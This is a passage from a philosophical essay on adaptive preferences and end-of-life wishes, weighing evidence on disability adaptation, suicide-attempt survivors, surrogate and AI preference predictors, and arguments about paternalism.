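| Test | Her early wish to die | Her later wish to live |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious adaptation (Elster) | Not suspect, since she still wants what she can't have | Suspect if she stopped caring about her losses without realising why |
| Content (Nussbaum, Khader) | Probably suspect, because it would end her life and she changes her mind in better conditions | Not suspect, unless she also accepts neglect |
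| Reflective endorsement (Bruckner) | Depends on how much she knows and how clearly she can think | Probably not suspect |
| Injustice (Enoch) | Suspect if prejudice or a lack of proper care produced it | Suspect if others wrongly denied her anything better |

The tests disagree most about the wish to die. Elster's test gives no reason to discount it, because Maya has not adapted to anything, while Khader's test probably does give a reason. The result of Nussbaum's test is less certain, because her list makes an exception for a life so reduced that it is not worth living, and someone would have to decide whether Maya's life is that reduced. On Enoch's test, the same wish could be autonomous in a patient whose city offers good care at home but not in one who faces life in an institution.

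The tests can also disagree about her wish to live. If Maya unconsciously lost interest in climbing and would now endorse her new outlook, she fails Elster's test and passes Bruckner's. Bruckner's test seems the better guide to what is good for her, because she is the one who has to live with that outlook. Her endorsement would be less convincing if she were content to stay in bed all day because nobody had told her she could have a powered wheelchair.

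### Wishes that come from illness or pressure

Elster's test misses some obvious reasons to doubt Maya's early wish. She might be severely depressed, confused by medication, or afraid that her parents will lose their house paying for her care. Enoch offers injustice as one source of lost autonomy and leaves room for others, such as false beliefs and mental incompetence. On such a mixed view, a preference can be degraded even if it isn't adaptive and nobody has acted unjustly.

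However, a preference formed during illness is not necessarily degraded. Maya could be depressed and still refuse the ventilator mainly because she has always thought it wrong to depend on a machine. It would help to know whether she held this view before the accident and whether she still wants to die when her depression improves. If the wish disappears with treatment, the illness probably produced it, but we have less reason to think so if the wish lasts.

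Family pressure calls for a different check. If Maya's parents have told her that she is a burden, a doctor could speak to her alone and ask what she would want if money were not a problem. But if she freely decides not to spend her parents' savings, her concern for them may be as much her own as her wish to walk. Dementia is harder than either, because the person may no longer be able to take part in such checks.

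### Suspicion in both directions

People tend to be more suspicious of a disabled person's contentment than of a healthy person's fear of disability. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 1994 that the fear deserves suspicion too. He held that a desire expresses a person's autonomy only if it satisfies her rational desires. A rational desire is like an informed preference, but it also requires her to imagine vividly what the outcome would be like for her. Savulescu described several psychological mechanisms that stop people from judging fairly what a disabled life would be like, so on his view a competent patient's wish to refuse treatment can obstruct her own autonomy.

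This argument fits Maya's first three months well. She could be competent and know the medical facts, but have no idea how she would spend an ordinary day two years later. But the argument requires vivid imagination, and few people could meet that standard before living with a disability. Patients who choose to stay alive may also misimagine what lies ahead, so if failing the standard made a choice non-autonomous, many decisions to accept treatment would be non-autonomous too. The argument seems more convincing as a reason to help patients imagine their future than as a reason to disregard what they say.

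The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes questions the assumption that disabled people have something bad to adapt to. In *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (Barnes 2009), she argues that disability is in no way a "sub-optimal" feature, though it may be a harm in a restricted sense. Being unable to climb stairs is a disadvantage in some buildings, but it need not make a person's life worse overall. Barnes calls this the "mere-difference" view.

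Barnes applies this view to adaptation in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). On Nussbaum and Sen's account, a preference is adaptive if limited options have pushed it towards something worse. To dismiss a disabled person's satisfaction as adaptive, we therefore need some reason to think that being disabled is worse. Her satisfaction is evidence against that claim, so we can't dismiss it by assuming the claim is true. A gay man in a hostile country also has fewer options than his straight neighbours, but most people would not conclude that he is mistaken to be glad he is gay.

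One objection to Barnes is that if disability were a mere difference, there would be nothing wrong with causing it. Guy Kahane and Savulescu find her answer unconvincing. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes says that they misconstrue the view and overlook why disability is especially hard to know about. Part of her answer is that becoming disabled can be very bad for a person even if being disabled is not. This distinction could explain Maya's change of mind. Her early misery may have come from losing the life she knew, and she may have wrongly assumed that the rest of her life would feel the same.

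The mere-difference view is less convincing for some conditions than for others. Constant pain is bad for most people however well society treats them, and Barnes's argument doesn't refute that. But it does show that we need evidence about a particular condition before we discount what people who live with it tell us.

It would also be a mistake to accept every report of satisfaction. *Disability, rationality, and justice* argues that widespread mistrust of disabled people is itself an injustice, but that people routinely adapt to mistreatment and say they are satisfied, so believing them may allow the mistreatment to continue. Maya may be right that her life is good but wrong to think that her care home treats her well.

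Strohmaier and Messerli separate preferences that change because we learn something from those that change more fundamentally. If Maya believed she would never enjoy a conversation again and then did enjoy one, she learned something. If she used to value independence above everything and now values company more, her values have changed. Learning makes her later preference better evidence of what is good for her than her earlier one. A change in values does so only if we have some reason to think that her new values are better or that her later values should count for more.

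### How far people adapt to disability

In *The Disability Paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger asked why many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life when outsiders think their lives must be bad. They interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. This result challenges the outsiders' view, although nearly half of that group did not describe their lives so favourably.

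Interviews of this kind leave open whether people claim to feel better than they do. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring mood from moment to moment. They compared 49 patients with kidney failure with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. The patients had dialysis three times a week, for about three hours each time. For seven days, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, in most cases once every 90 minutes during the day. At each beep, they rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

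| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average mood during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate of mood in a typical week, made at the end | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Estimate of mood if on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimate of mood if never ill | 1.16 | – |

The gap of 0.13 in measured mood between the dialysis patients and the healthy people was not statistically significant, and the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.23. The healthy people expected that their average mood would be negative if they were on dialysis, but the patients' average mood was clearly positive. The patients were also wrong to think that they would have been much happier if they had never been ill, since the healthy people were hardly happier than they were.

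Only 35 per cent of the patients Riis and colleagues approached agreed to take part, so the sample may have left out the unhappiest. The researchers checked this by giving a questionnaire to patients who had declined, and their average mood was 0.74. The remaining weakness is that all the patients had been on dialysis for at least three months, and for 3.3 years on average. The study therefore can't show how anyone's mood changed, and it excludes people who died or stopped treatment early.

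It also measured mood, not preferences, and people can be content with a condition without having an adaptive preference for it. The patients still thought that good health would have made them happier, so they had probably not come to prefer being ill. Enoch mentions similar findings about people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Those with a permanent colostomy are happier than they expected to be, and happier than those with a temporary one, but they would still rather not have it.

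Maya's injury is more severe than kidney failure, and the closest evidence comes from people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed and often communicate by moving their eyes. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues invited 168 members of a French patients' association to take part in *A Survey on Self-Assessed Well-Being in a Cohort of Chronic Locked-In Syndrome Patients* (2011). Of the 91 who replied, 65 gave enough information about their quality of life. Of these 65, 47 (72 per cent) said they were happy and 18 (28 per cent) said they were unhappy.

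The 47 happy respondents were only 28 per cent of everyone invited, and we don't know how the others felt. People who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy, which could mean that they had adapted or that the unhappiest had died or left the association. Only 7 per cent said they wanted euthanasia, but 58 per cent did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Some of them may have been glad to be alive without wanting doctors to do everything possible to keep them alive.

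Surveys that follow the same people before and after they become disabled are less encouraging. Richard Lucas used large German and British surveys in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007). Life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little in the following years. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2008), by Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, found more recovery in British data. They estimated that people regained about half of the lost satisfaction after a moderate disability and about 30 per cent after a severe one.

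These findings may not contradict those about dialysis. Someone can enjoy most of her day and still be less satisfied with her life as a whole, because she thinks about her career or her marriage when asked about her life. But the surveys of life satisfaction follow individuals over time, so they are better evidence about how far people recover. It seems that many people adapt much better than outsiders expect, and that many never fully recover.

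A person may also give her life the same rating as before because she has lowered her standards for what counts as a good life. Suppose that Maya rated her life at 7 before the accident, 3 just after it and 6 two years later. She seems to have regained three of the four points she lost. But if she would have rated her current life at 4 by her old standards, she has regained only one.

Riis and colleagues could not rule out shifting standards, but they doubted that these explained their results. In earlier research, the gap between patients and healthy people was larger when the points on the scale were clearly defined. If shifting standards caused the gap, clear definitions should have made it smaller. Bruno and colleagues' scale also offers some protection against the problem, because it ran from the worst time in the patient's life to the best time the patient could remember from before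 the syndrome.

Other evidence suggests that standards do shift. Diabetic patients with kidney failure rated their quality of life at 5.23 on average before a pancreas and kidney transplant, and at 7 after a successful one. Eighteen months later, they rated their life before the operation at only 3.05 on average. They may have realised how bad things had been, or the contrast may have distorted their memories. Mark Fabian designed two surveys, with 278 and 1,050 respondents, to make faulty memory an unlikely explanation. In *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data for Welfare Analysis* (2022), he reports that people still seemed to change how they used the scale.

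Shifting standards matter less when the question is whether someone would rather be alive. Maya's 6 might mean less than it used to, but if she says she is glad she didn't die, she is comparing two options rather than choosing a point on a scale. In a 1994 survey by Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues, 18 per cent of emergency care providers thought they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92 per cent of people who had such an injury were glad to be alive. A change in how people use rating scales can't easily explain so large a gap, although the survey could include only people who had survived.

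### Poor evidence and permission to interfere

Calling a preference adaptive can mean that it is poor evidence of what is good for the person or that other people are permitted to override it, but the first claim does not imply the second.

Finding a flaw in how a preference was formed doesn't show that the opposite preference is right. Suppose Maya's gladness to be alive has a strength of +4 each year, and we suspect half of it comes from lowered hopes. We might count it as +2, but we would have no reason to count it as −4. Similarly, if ignorance explains her early wish to die, we should give that wish less weight as evidence, but we still need another reason to think that living would be good for her. The experience of people with similar injuries could provide one.

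Begon, a political philosopher, points out that a preference can also be a poor guide to what society owes someone. If Maya says she is happy to stay indoors, she may be rational and right about what suits her. The city should still build ramps, because her right to use the library doesn't depend on whether she has learned to do without it.

Enoch explains why it takes much more than poor evidence to justify interference. He distinguishes two values that people call autonomy: "nonalienation", which means living by one's own deep commitments, and "sovereignty", which means having the last word. If injustice shaped Maya's wish to die, acting on it may not count as living by her own commitments. But a doctor who overruled her would still take away her sovereignty.

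We normally have a reason to leave people alone because their choices express their own values. He accepts what he calls the "dangerous" conclusion that this reason weakens, perhaps to nothing, when injustice has shaped what they want. That weakens or removes one objection to interference but gives no reason to interfere. Other objections remain, including the value of sovereignty, the harm that interventions often do, and the difficulty of knowing whether someone has adapted or is choosing the best of bad options.

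If Maya wants to die because the only alternative is a badly run institution, her wish may not be adaptive. She may be right that death is better than that life. Forcing her to stay on the ventilator without improving her care would take away the option she prefers and leave her with the one she fears. Enoch argues that the state may have a duty to provide decent options long before anyone faces such a choice. In Maya's case, that would mean offering her proper care at home.

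Maya's later wish to live would deserve respect even if it were adaptive. A doctor might be right that she is glad to be alive only because she has forgotten how good life used to be, but that would not entitle him to switch off her ventilator against her will, just as a negative total would not entitle him to end Ana's life.

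## How well later preferences about living can be predicted

In the first months after her accident, Maya doesn't know that she will be glad to be alive two years later. She and her parents can each forecast how she will feel, and a statistical model could do so from the records of people with similar injuries. How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on how we would use it, and Ana's case gives us a standard.

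### How likely the bad years would have to be

The earlier calculation assumed that if Ana's five bad years didn't happen, she would be indifferent to being alive in those years. But she might enjoy them. Let *p* be the probability of the bad course, in which each year scores −4, and suppose that each year otherwise scores +4. If we give every year equal weight, leave out now-for-then preferences and score death at 0, Ana's expected total for living is:

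10 − 20*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 30 − 40*p*

This total is negative only if *p*, the probability of the bad course, is above 0.75, compared with 0.5 on the earlier assumption. If *p* is 0.6, Ana's total is −2 on the earlier assumption and +6 on this one. A doctor who tells her only how likely the bad years are therefore leaves out half of what she needs to know.

The threshold also depends on how long the later period lasts and how much it counts. If it lasted twenty years instead of five, the threshold would fall to about 56 per cent. If each later year counted half as much as a present year, the total would not be negative even if the bad course were certain.

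These figures treat the choice as final, but Ana may later be free to refuse the treatment keeping her alive. If she knows by the end of the first later year which course she is on, she will have at most one bad year, so her expected total is 10 − 4*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or 30 − 24*p*. That is +6 even if the bad course is certain. The 75 per cent threshold therefore matters mainly when she won't be able to decide again, for instance because her illness will leave her unable to.

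### What people expect to want

People usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change, but they underestimate how far. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, call this tendency projection bias. In their simplest model, a person's forecast is a mixture of what she will want and what she wants already:

predicted preference = (1 − *α*) × later preference + *α* × present preference

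If *α* is 0, she predicts her later preference correctly. If *α* is 1, she expects to keep wanting exactly what she wants today.

A moderate bias does little harm when tastes change only slightly, but Ben's preference changes sign, from −10 now to +4 later. If *α* is 0.5, he will predict −3 for each later year, so he will correctly expect to feel better than he does now but wrongly expect that he will still want to be dead. His forecast has the wrong sign whenever *α* is above 2/7 (about 0.29). The same is true of Ana's forecast. At 0.5, she would expect her bad years to score +3 each.

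An experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, described by Loewenstein and his co-authors, gives a rough idea of how large the bias can be. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, at a time of day when they could expect to be either hungry or full. Of those who were hungry when they chose and would be hungry again, 78 per cent picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 26 per cent of those who were full both times. The figure was 56 per cent for workers who were full but would be hungry, and 42 per cent for those who were hungry but would be full. If we treat these percentages as strengths of preference, *α* is about 0.42 for workers going from full to hungry and 0.31 for those going from hungry to full. Both values are just high enough to give Ben's forecast the wrong sign, but we shouldn't assume that wishes to live behave like preferences for snacks.

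Medicine also provides some evidence. Christopher Jepson and colleagues asked people waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life in a year, with and without a transplant. A year later, those who had received a kidney rated their quality of life lower than they had predicted, and those still waiting rated theirs higher.

Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings "affective forecasting". According to the research summary in *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, people often predict correctly whether an event will make them feel good or bad, but expect the feeling to be stronger than it turns out to be. The term "impact bias" covers both this error and overestimates of how long a feeling will last. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* treats the bias as robust, but mentions recent criticism of the methods used to study it.

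We can't correct all these errors by telling people that things will be better than they fear, because some errors go the other way. *Divergent directions of bias* describes patients who choose between types of dialysis by their medical effectiveness and underestimate how much the repeated treatments will wear them down. People may also underestimate how much noise will bother them, since they seem to expect to get used to it and then find it more and more irritating. If Ana's bad years would be like this, her forecast may be too optimistic.

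Forecasts can sometimes be improved. Peter Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson brought healthy people's predictions about illness closer to what patients report by getting them to think carefully about how people adapt. A doctor could try this with Maya. But she would still be predicting how she will feel, and even if she got that right, she could be wrong about whether she will want to live.

### How often seriously ill patients change their minds

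Seriously ill patients often change their preferences about treatment, so their later preferences can't always be predicted by assuming that they will stay the same. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies, covering 5,711 patients, that had asked patients at least twice about matters such as resuscitation, where they wanted to die, and whether they cared more about living longer or being comfortable. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

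This result makes preferences look harder to predict than they are. Murali and colleagues counted patients as unstable if they changed an answer even once, so patients who were asked more often had more chances to be counted. When a study gave several figures, they used the highest. Among the 15 studies that the reviewers rated as good, the share of unstable patients was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra round of questions, while the length of the study made no clear difference.

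Suppose patients answer yes or no to a treatment, and each has a 10 per cent chance of switching between one interview and the next. After two interviews, 10 per cent will have changed their minds. After seven, the largest number in the review, 47 per cent will have done so at least once, although these patients are no more changeable than the others. Some will also have switched back, so only about 37 per cent will give a different answer in the seventh interview than in the first. A forecaster needs the 37 per cent figure, which we can't work out from the number of patients who ever changed.

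The review could also understate instability, because a few of the studies treated patients who dropped out as if their preferences had stayed the same. The review found that preferences shifted with patients' health, their emotional state and their understanding of how ill they were. These causes are hard to foresee, but it seems we would have to predict a patient's illness and mood to predict what she will want. None of the studies that looked at age or gender found that either made a difference.

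How stable preferences appear also depends on how people are asked about them. Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020), in *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, questioned 82 frail people with a median age of 84 up to three times over six months. They asked each person to rate the importance of six aims, such as staying independent and keeping out of hospital, and to say which mattered most. Of those who answered more than once, 82 per cent changed the aim they put first. Yet for each aim, between 61 and 86 per cent of people never moved their rating by more than one point on a five-point scale. Someone who cares almost equally about independence and avoiding hospital can change which they put first with little change in how much they value either.

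Extending life was the least stable of the six aims. Only 61 per cent of people kept roughly the same rating for it, and about as many raised it sharply as lowered it. In longer interviews with 17 of the participants, some expected their preferences to stay the same, but their questionnaire answers changed. Others expected changes that didn't happen.

A much larger Dutch study, *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018), seems to contradict all this. It followed more than 5,000 people who had written advance directives, which are instructions for their care in case they lose the ability to decide. Every eighteen months, the researchers asked whether anything important had happened, such as a change in health or a death in the family, and if so, whether it had changed their views about the end of life. Each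 time, about 97 or 98 per cent of those who answered said their views were the same or had become stronger.

But van Wijmen and colleagues asked people whether their wishes had changed, and did not compare what they wanted at different times. Someone who assumes she used to want what she wants today will report no change even if there was one. The participants also belonged to associations with firm positions on the end of life, one supporting a self-chosen death and the other a Christian group opposed to it. They had probably thought about the matter more than most people, so their views may well have been more settled. I would not expect the same stability from someone like Maya, who had never considered the question before her accident.

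Most of this research is about treatments, and less of it is about whether people would rather be alive. In *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) found 39 original studies of how older people's preferences develop. Of the 48 kinds of preference measured, 26 concerned treatments and only five concerned assisted dying or a wish to die. The studies included few people over 80 or from ethnic minorities. So we can't simply use studies of what treatments patients would accept to predict whether Ana will want to live.

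### The will to live from day to day

Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999) measured the will to live more directly in *Will to live in the terminally ill*. They asked 168 cancer patients in a palliative care unit, where care aims to relieve suffering, to mark the strength of their will to live on a 100-millimetre line twice a day. A patient's rating typically changed by less than 10 millimetres, whether over twelve hours or thirty days. But patients' largest changes averaged 33 millimetres over twelve hours and 68 millimetres over thirty days.

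A patient's rating today usually predicts her rating tomorrow well, but it is occasionally far off. Measuring the largest change has the same weakness as counting people who ever changed, because both figures tend to grow with the number of ratings. Even so, a swing of a third of the scale within half a day is a reason not to treat a single statement as settled. The best predictors of the will to live were depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general well-being, and doctors can often treat at least the first three.

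Psychiatric News reported that Tataryn and Chochinov later grouped the patients by how their ratings changed over time. *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* (Julião, Antunes and colleagues, 2025) did the same for patients in Portugal and Spain who gave daily ratings for up to thirty days.

| Will to live | Canada (164 patients) | Portugal and Spain (104 patients) |
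|---|---|---|
| Stayed high | 95 | 56 |
| Stayed moderate | 19 | 18 |
| Stayed low | 5 | 4 |
| Fell | 29 | 23 |
| Rose | 16 | 3 |

In both groups, more than half of the patients kept a strong will to live. If everyone whose will to live fell had started with a strong one, then among patients who began like Ana, it fell in 23 per cent of the Canadians and 29 per cent of the other group. Both figures are far below 75 per cent, and some of the patients whose will to live fell may still have been far from wishing to be dead.

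There are far fewer patients like Ben. In Canada, 16 gained will to live and 5 stayed low, while in Portugal and Spain, 3 gained it and 4 stayed low. With only 28 people and such different results, we can't give Ben a probability. All of these patients were seriously ill, most with cancer, and researchers followed them for weeks. Someone with five years ahead of him has more time to recover, but also for other things to go wrong.

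### People who survived a suicide attempt

People who have survived a suicide attempt are a closer parallel to Ben, because they wanted to die, at least for a time, and can tell us how they feel about being alive. *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]* (Teismann, Britton and Forkmann, 2024) reports that 35 per cent are glad to have survived, 36 to 43 per cent are ambivalent, and 14 to 22 per cent regret it. These figures come from two studies of hospital patients, *Suicide Attempters' Reaction to Survival as a Risk Factor for Eventual Suicide* (Henriques, Wenzel and colleagues, 2005) and *Method of Suicide Attempt and Reaction to Survival* (Bhaskaran, Wang and colleagues, 2014).

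| | Philadelphia, 1970–75 (Henriques) | Winnipeg, 2009–12 (Bhaskaran) |
|---|---|---|
| Glad to be alive | 140 (35.6%) | 326 (35.4%) |
| Ambivalent | 168 (42.7%) | 335 (36.3%) |
| Wished they had died | 85 (21.6%) | 136 (14.8%) |
| No reaction recorded | Left out of the study | 125 (13.6%) |
| Total | 393 | 922 |

Bhaskaran and colleagues report that 13.6 per cent of patients wished they had died, but 136 out of 922 is 14.8 per cent, so the last range should start at 15 rather than 14. If we exclude the 125 patients with no recorded reaction, the Winnipeg figures become 41, 42 and 17 per cent. The two studies then agree fairly well, although they took place more than thirty years apart.

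The reactions in both studies date from the patient's first days or even hours in hospital. In Winnipeg, a psychiatrist or trainee judged the reaction after interviewing the patient. These results show how people feel in the middle of a crisis, not how many will be glad a year later, so we can't use 35 per cent as the chance that Ben will come to be glad he lived.

The large ambivalent group also casts doubt on our description of Ben, because a steady −10 for a whole year is probably a poor description of many people in his position. Teismann and colleagues cite a survey in which 94 per cent of suicidal people said they had at some time argued with themselves about whether to live or die. In another study they cite, half of those who had attempted suicide said they had still been ambivalent during the attempt. Someone in this state wishes both to live and to die, and the relative strength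 of these wishes can change within a day.

Repeat attempts give some indirect evidence. Over six months, 82 of the Winnipeg patients (9 per cent) came back to the hospitals after another attempt. Those who had been ambivalent were about as likely to return as those who had wished they were dead, and both groups were more than twice as likely to return as those who had been glad, so ambivalence should not reassure anyone.

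Henriques and colleagues had information on 393 patients over five to ten years, during which 20 (5 per cent) died by suicide. Among the 85 who had at first wished they had died, 8 (9 per cent) died by suicide, compared with 4 per cent of everyone else. Even among people who regretted surviving, about nine in ten had not died by suicide by the end of the study. David Owens and colleagues found a similar overall rate in a 2002 review of research on self-harm, in which more than 5 per cent had died by suicide after nine years.

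Wenzel, Berchick and colleagues report a higher figure in *Predictors of suicide relative to other deaths in patients with suicide attempts*. They looked at patients thirty years after a hospital stay for a suicide attempt or suicidal thoughts. Of 297 who had died, 55 (19 per cent) had died by suicide. This percentage leaves out the patients who were still alive, so it greatly overstates a patient's risk of suicide.

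People who don't die by suicide aren't necessarily glad to be alive. They may go on living out of duty, or because the wish to die comes and goes. *Taking care of oneself by regaining control* reports interviews with people forty to fifty years after they attempted suicide during severe depression. They described getting professional care, finding relief from an overwhelming situation and deciding to go on living, often moving back and forth between these steps. Students in *The Impact of Attempted Suicide on Young Adults* said suicidal feelings can fade, but they still feared the feelings would return. These accounts explain how a change like Ben's can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

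All of this evidence leaves out the people who died. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 people in a group of 100 died and that 32 of the 90 survivors were glad to have survived. The share for the whole group would be 42 per cent if all of those who died would have been glad to survive, and 32 per cent if none would. We can't tell where the true share lies between these limits, because those who died may have been more determined than the others, or just as ambivalent and less lucky. Long-term studies also miss some of the unhappiest survivors, who will have died before anyone could interview them again.

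The evidence supports a modest claim about later preferences. The wish to die is often mixed and often changes, and most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. It is a separate question whether a rescue would be justified even if we could confidently predict that the person would later be glad of it.

### How well relatives predict

When a patient can't speak for herself, doctors often ask a relative, known as a surrogate, what she would have chosen. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006). The researchers in these studies typically described an imaginary illness and a treatment, asked the patient whether she would want the treatment, and asked the surrogate to guess her answer. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time,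 compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing.

Surrogates predicted a patient's choices no more accurately when she had chosen them herself or had talked to them about her wishes. *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (Peter Ditto and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment with 401 older outpatients, in which surrogates who had read the patient's directive, or had discussed it with her, did no better than surrogates who had done neither.

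One reason may be that surrogates project their own preferences onto patients. In *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (2001), Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found that surrogates' predictions were closer to their own preferences than to the patient's. A simpler experiment in the paper by Loewenstein and colleagues shows the same tendency. People who owned a coffee mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, and people without one would pay $1.85. Owners guessed that the others would pay $3.93, and those without mugs guessed that owners would want $4.39. Both groups adjusted in the right direction, but only a little more than half as far as they should have.

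The figure of 68 per cent also measures only how often predictions match what patients say now about an imagined future, which is a now-for-then preference. Suppose Maya had said before her accident that she would rather die than live with paralysis. Her mother's prediction would count as correct if it matched that answer, even though Maya wants the opposite two years after the accident.

We can estimate how much accuracy a surrogate's guess loses over time. Suppose a surrogate has a 68 per cent chance of guessing a patient's present yes-or-no choice, and that one patient in five later reverses her choice, whether or not the surrogate guessed it correctly. The guess then has a 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 61 per cent chance of matching her later choice. A mother who has watched her daughter Maya get over earlier losses might do better if someone asked her directly what Maya will want in two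 years, which is not the question surrogates usually face.

### Statistical and AI predictors

Some bioethicists have proposed predicting patients' choices from data about other people. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz and his co-authors tried a simple rule, which assumes that a patient wants a life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate, and does not want it otherwise. In the scenarios they examined, the rule was right about 78 per cent of the time, as often as surrogates were.

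Annette Rid and Wendler later developed the idea of a "patient preference predictor", which would use a large survey and facts such as a patient's age, sex and religion to estimate what she would choose. The obvious objection is that it would treat her as a typical member of a group. If 80 per cent of women of Maya's age would want a ventilator, that is useful to know, but it doesn't take account of her own reasons and will mislead her doctors if she is one of the other 20 per cent.

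Brian Earp and colleagues responded to this complaint in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They proposed adapting a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to one person. It would learn from her writing, such as emails and social media posts, and from any records of her earlier medical decisions. Doctors and relatives could then ask it what she would choose and why. They argued that such a system was feasible and desirable but gave no accuracy figures.

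A related experiment suggests that the idea is plausible. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then tried to answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. This is a sensible way to score a predictor, because we shouldn't expect a model to match people's answers better than they do themselves. However, the questions were about general social attitudes, and two weeks is a short time.

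The main difficulty with using a personalised predictor for people like Maya is that it learns from a person's past. If it learned from everything Maya wrote before the accident, it might reproduce very accurately what she would have said then about living with paralysis. But it would predict her choice only at that time, and the more closely it copied her old outlook, the more surely it would miss how that outlook changed afterwards. Earp and colleagues wanted to know what a patient would choose if she could still decide, and her past outlook may be the right basis for predicting that, but it is the wrong basis for predicting whether she will be glad to be alive.

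We could instead use a model to predict what Maya will want in two years. The model would then need data on how other people's preferences changed after similar injuries, which would make it less personal. Those data would leave out people who had died or were too unhappy to answer, so the model might predict too often that people will be glad to be alive.

Even if a good model predicts the bad course for Ana, the chance that she will take it could be well below the 75 per cent threshold. Suppose that a quarter of people like her take the bad course, which is roughly the share of patients in the palliative care studies whose strong will to live declined. Suppose the model is correct for 80 per cent of the people who will take the bad course and 80 per cent of those who won't. Out of 100 people, it would correctly predict the bad course for 20 of the 25 who will take it, and wrongly predict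 it for 15 of the other 75. So if the model predicts the bad course for Ana, the chance that it is right is 20 out of 35, or 57 per cent.

At that probability, her expected total for living is still about +7. With a predictor that was right 68 per cent of the time, like the surrogates, the chance would be only 41 per cent. To reach 75 per cent, the model would have to predict what people want years later and be correct for about 90 per cent of them, which is harder than predicting the treatment they would choose today.

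## Overriding a present wish for the sake of a later one

Even if we knew from perfect forecasts that Ben would be glad to be alive and that Ana would wish she had died, we would still need to know when, if ever, a later wish permits us to override a present one. Philosophers have defended interference on the grounds that the present choice isn't voluntary, that we owe the later self protection, or that the person will eventually consent.

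### Choices that are not voluntary enough

The man on Mill's bridge doesn't know it is unsafe, so holding him back doesn't go against anything he has chosen. Joel Feinberg, who developed soft paternalism from cases like this, held that the riskier an act is and the harder its effects are to reverse, the more voluntary the choice must be before others have to respect it. We can let a man who is half asleep choose his own lunch, but we might stop him from signing away his house.

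On this view, Ben's wish to die has to meet the highest standard. If he arrives at a hospital in distress, nobody can tell at once whether his wish meets that standard, so doctors may keep him safe while they find out. Ana's wish to live has to meet a much lower standard, because she can usually change her mind later. If she has misunderstood her illness, her doctors should correct the mistake, but they can't treat her as if she had chosen to die.

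The standard also becomes impossible to meet if doctors take the wish to die as proof that someone isn't thinking clearly. No such wish would then count as voluntary, and soft paternalism would permit as much interference as hard paternalism does.

Richard Arneson defends hard paternalism using the case of a teenager who overreacts to a moderate setback and decides to kill himself. Arneson thinks we should stop him even if his choice is voluntary, because his life matters far more than a small loss of self-determination. Most people would agree that we should stop him, but perhaps because they expect him to feel differently soon. If we knew he would find every later year unbearable, the case for stopping him would be much weaker. So both his later wishes and the quality of his present choice seem to matter.

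### Protecting a later self from the present one

The legal philosopher Donald Regan considered a motorcyclist who refuses to wear a helmet and is badly injured. If the injured man differs enough from the carefree rider, we can think of him as partly another person. Making the rider wear a helmet is then rather like preventing harm to someone else, which even Mill allowed.

Parfit argued similarly about a boy who takes up smoking and hardly cares that it may cause him great suffering in fifty years. In Parfit's view, we ought not to do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people, and others should prevent great imprudence even if they have to use coercion. The example also weakens the objection that each person knows her own values best, because the boy has no special insight into what he will value at seventy.

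The argument works less well when one of the options is death. The motorcyclist will probably have a later self whether or not he wears a helmet, and we want that later self to be uninjured. If Ben dies, he will have no later selves, so nobody will be in the injured rider's position. Ana's later selves will exist if we leave her alone, and they will suffer. If we treated later selves as other people, we would seem to have a stronger reason to kill Ana than to rescue Ben.

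A defender can reply that there are limits on what we may do to protect other people. We may not kill a woman to stop her from conceiving a child who would suffer, and for the same reason we may not kill Ana to spare her later selves. We could still make sure she has good pain relief in year three. The defender can say that Ben is one person who would lose his own future. That is a good reason to rescue him, but it no longer depends on treating his later self as someone else.

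### Later consent

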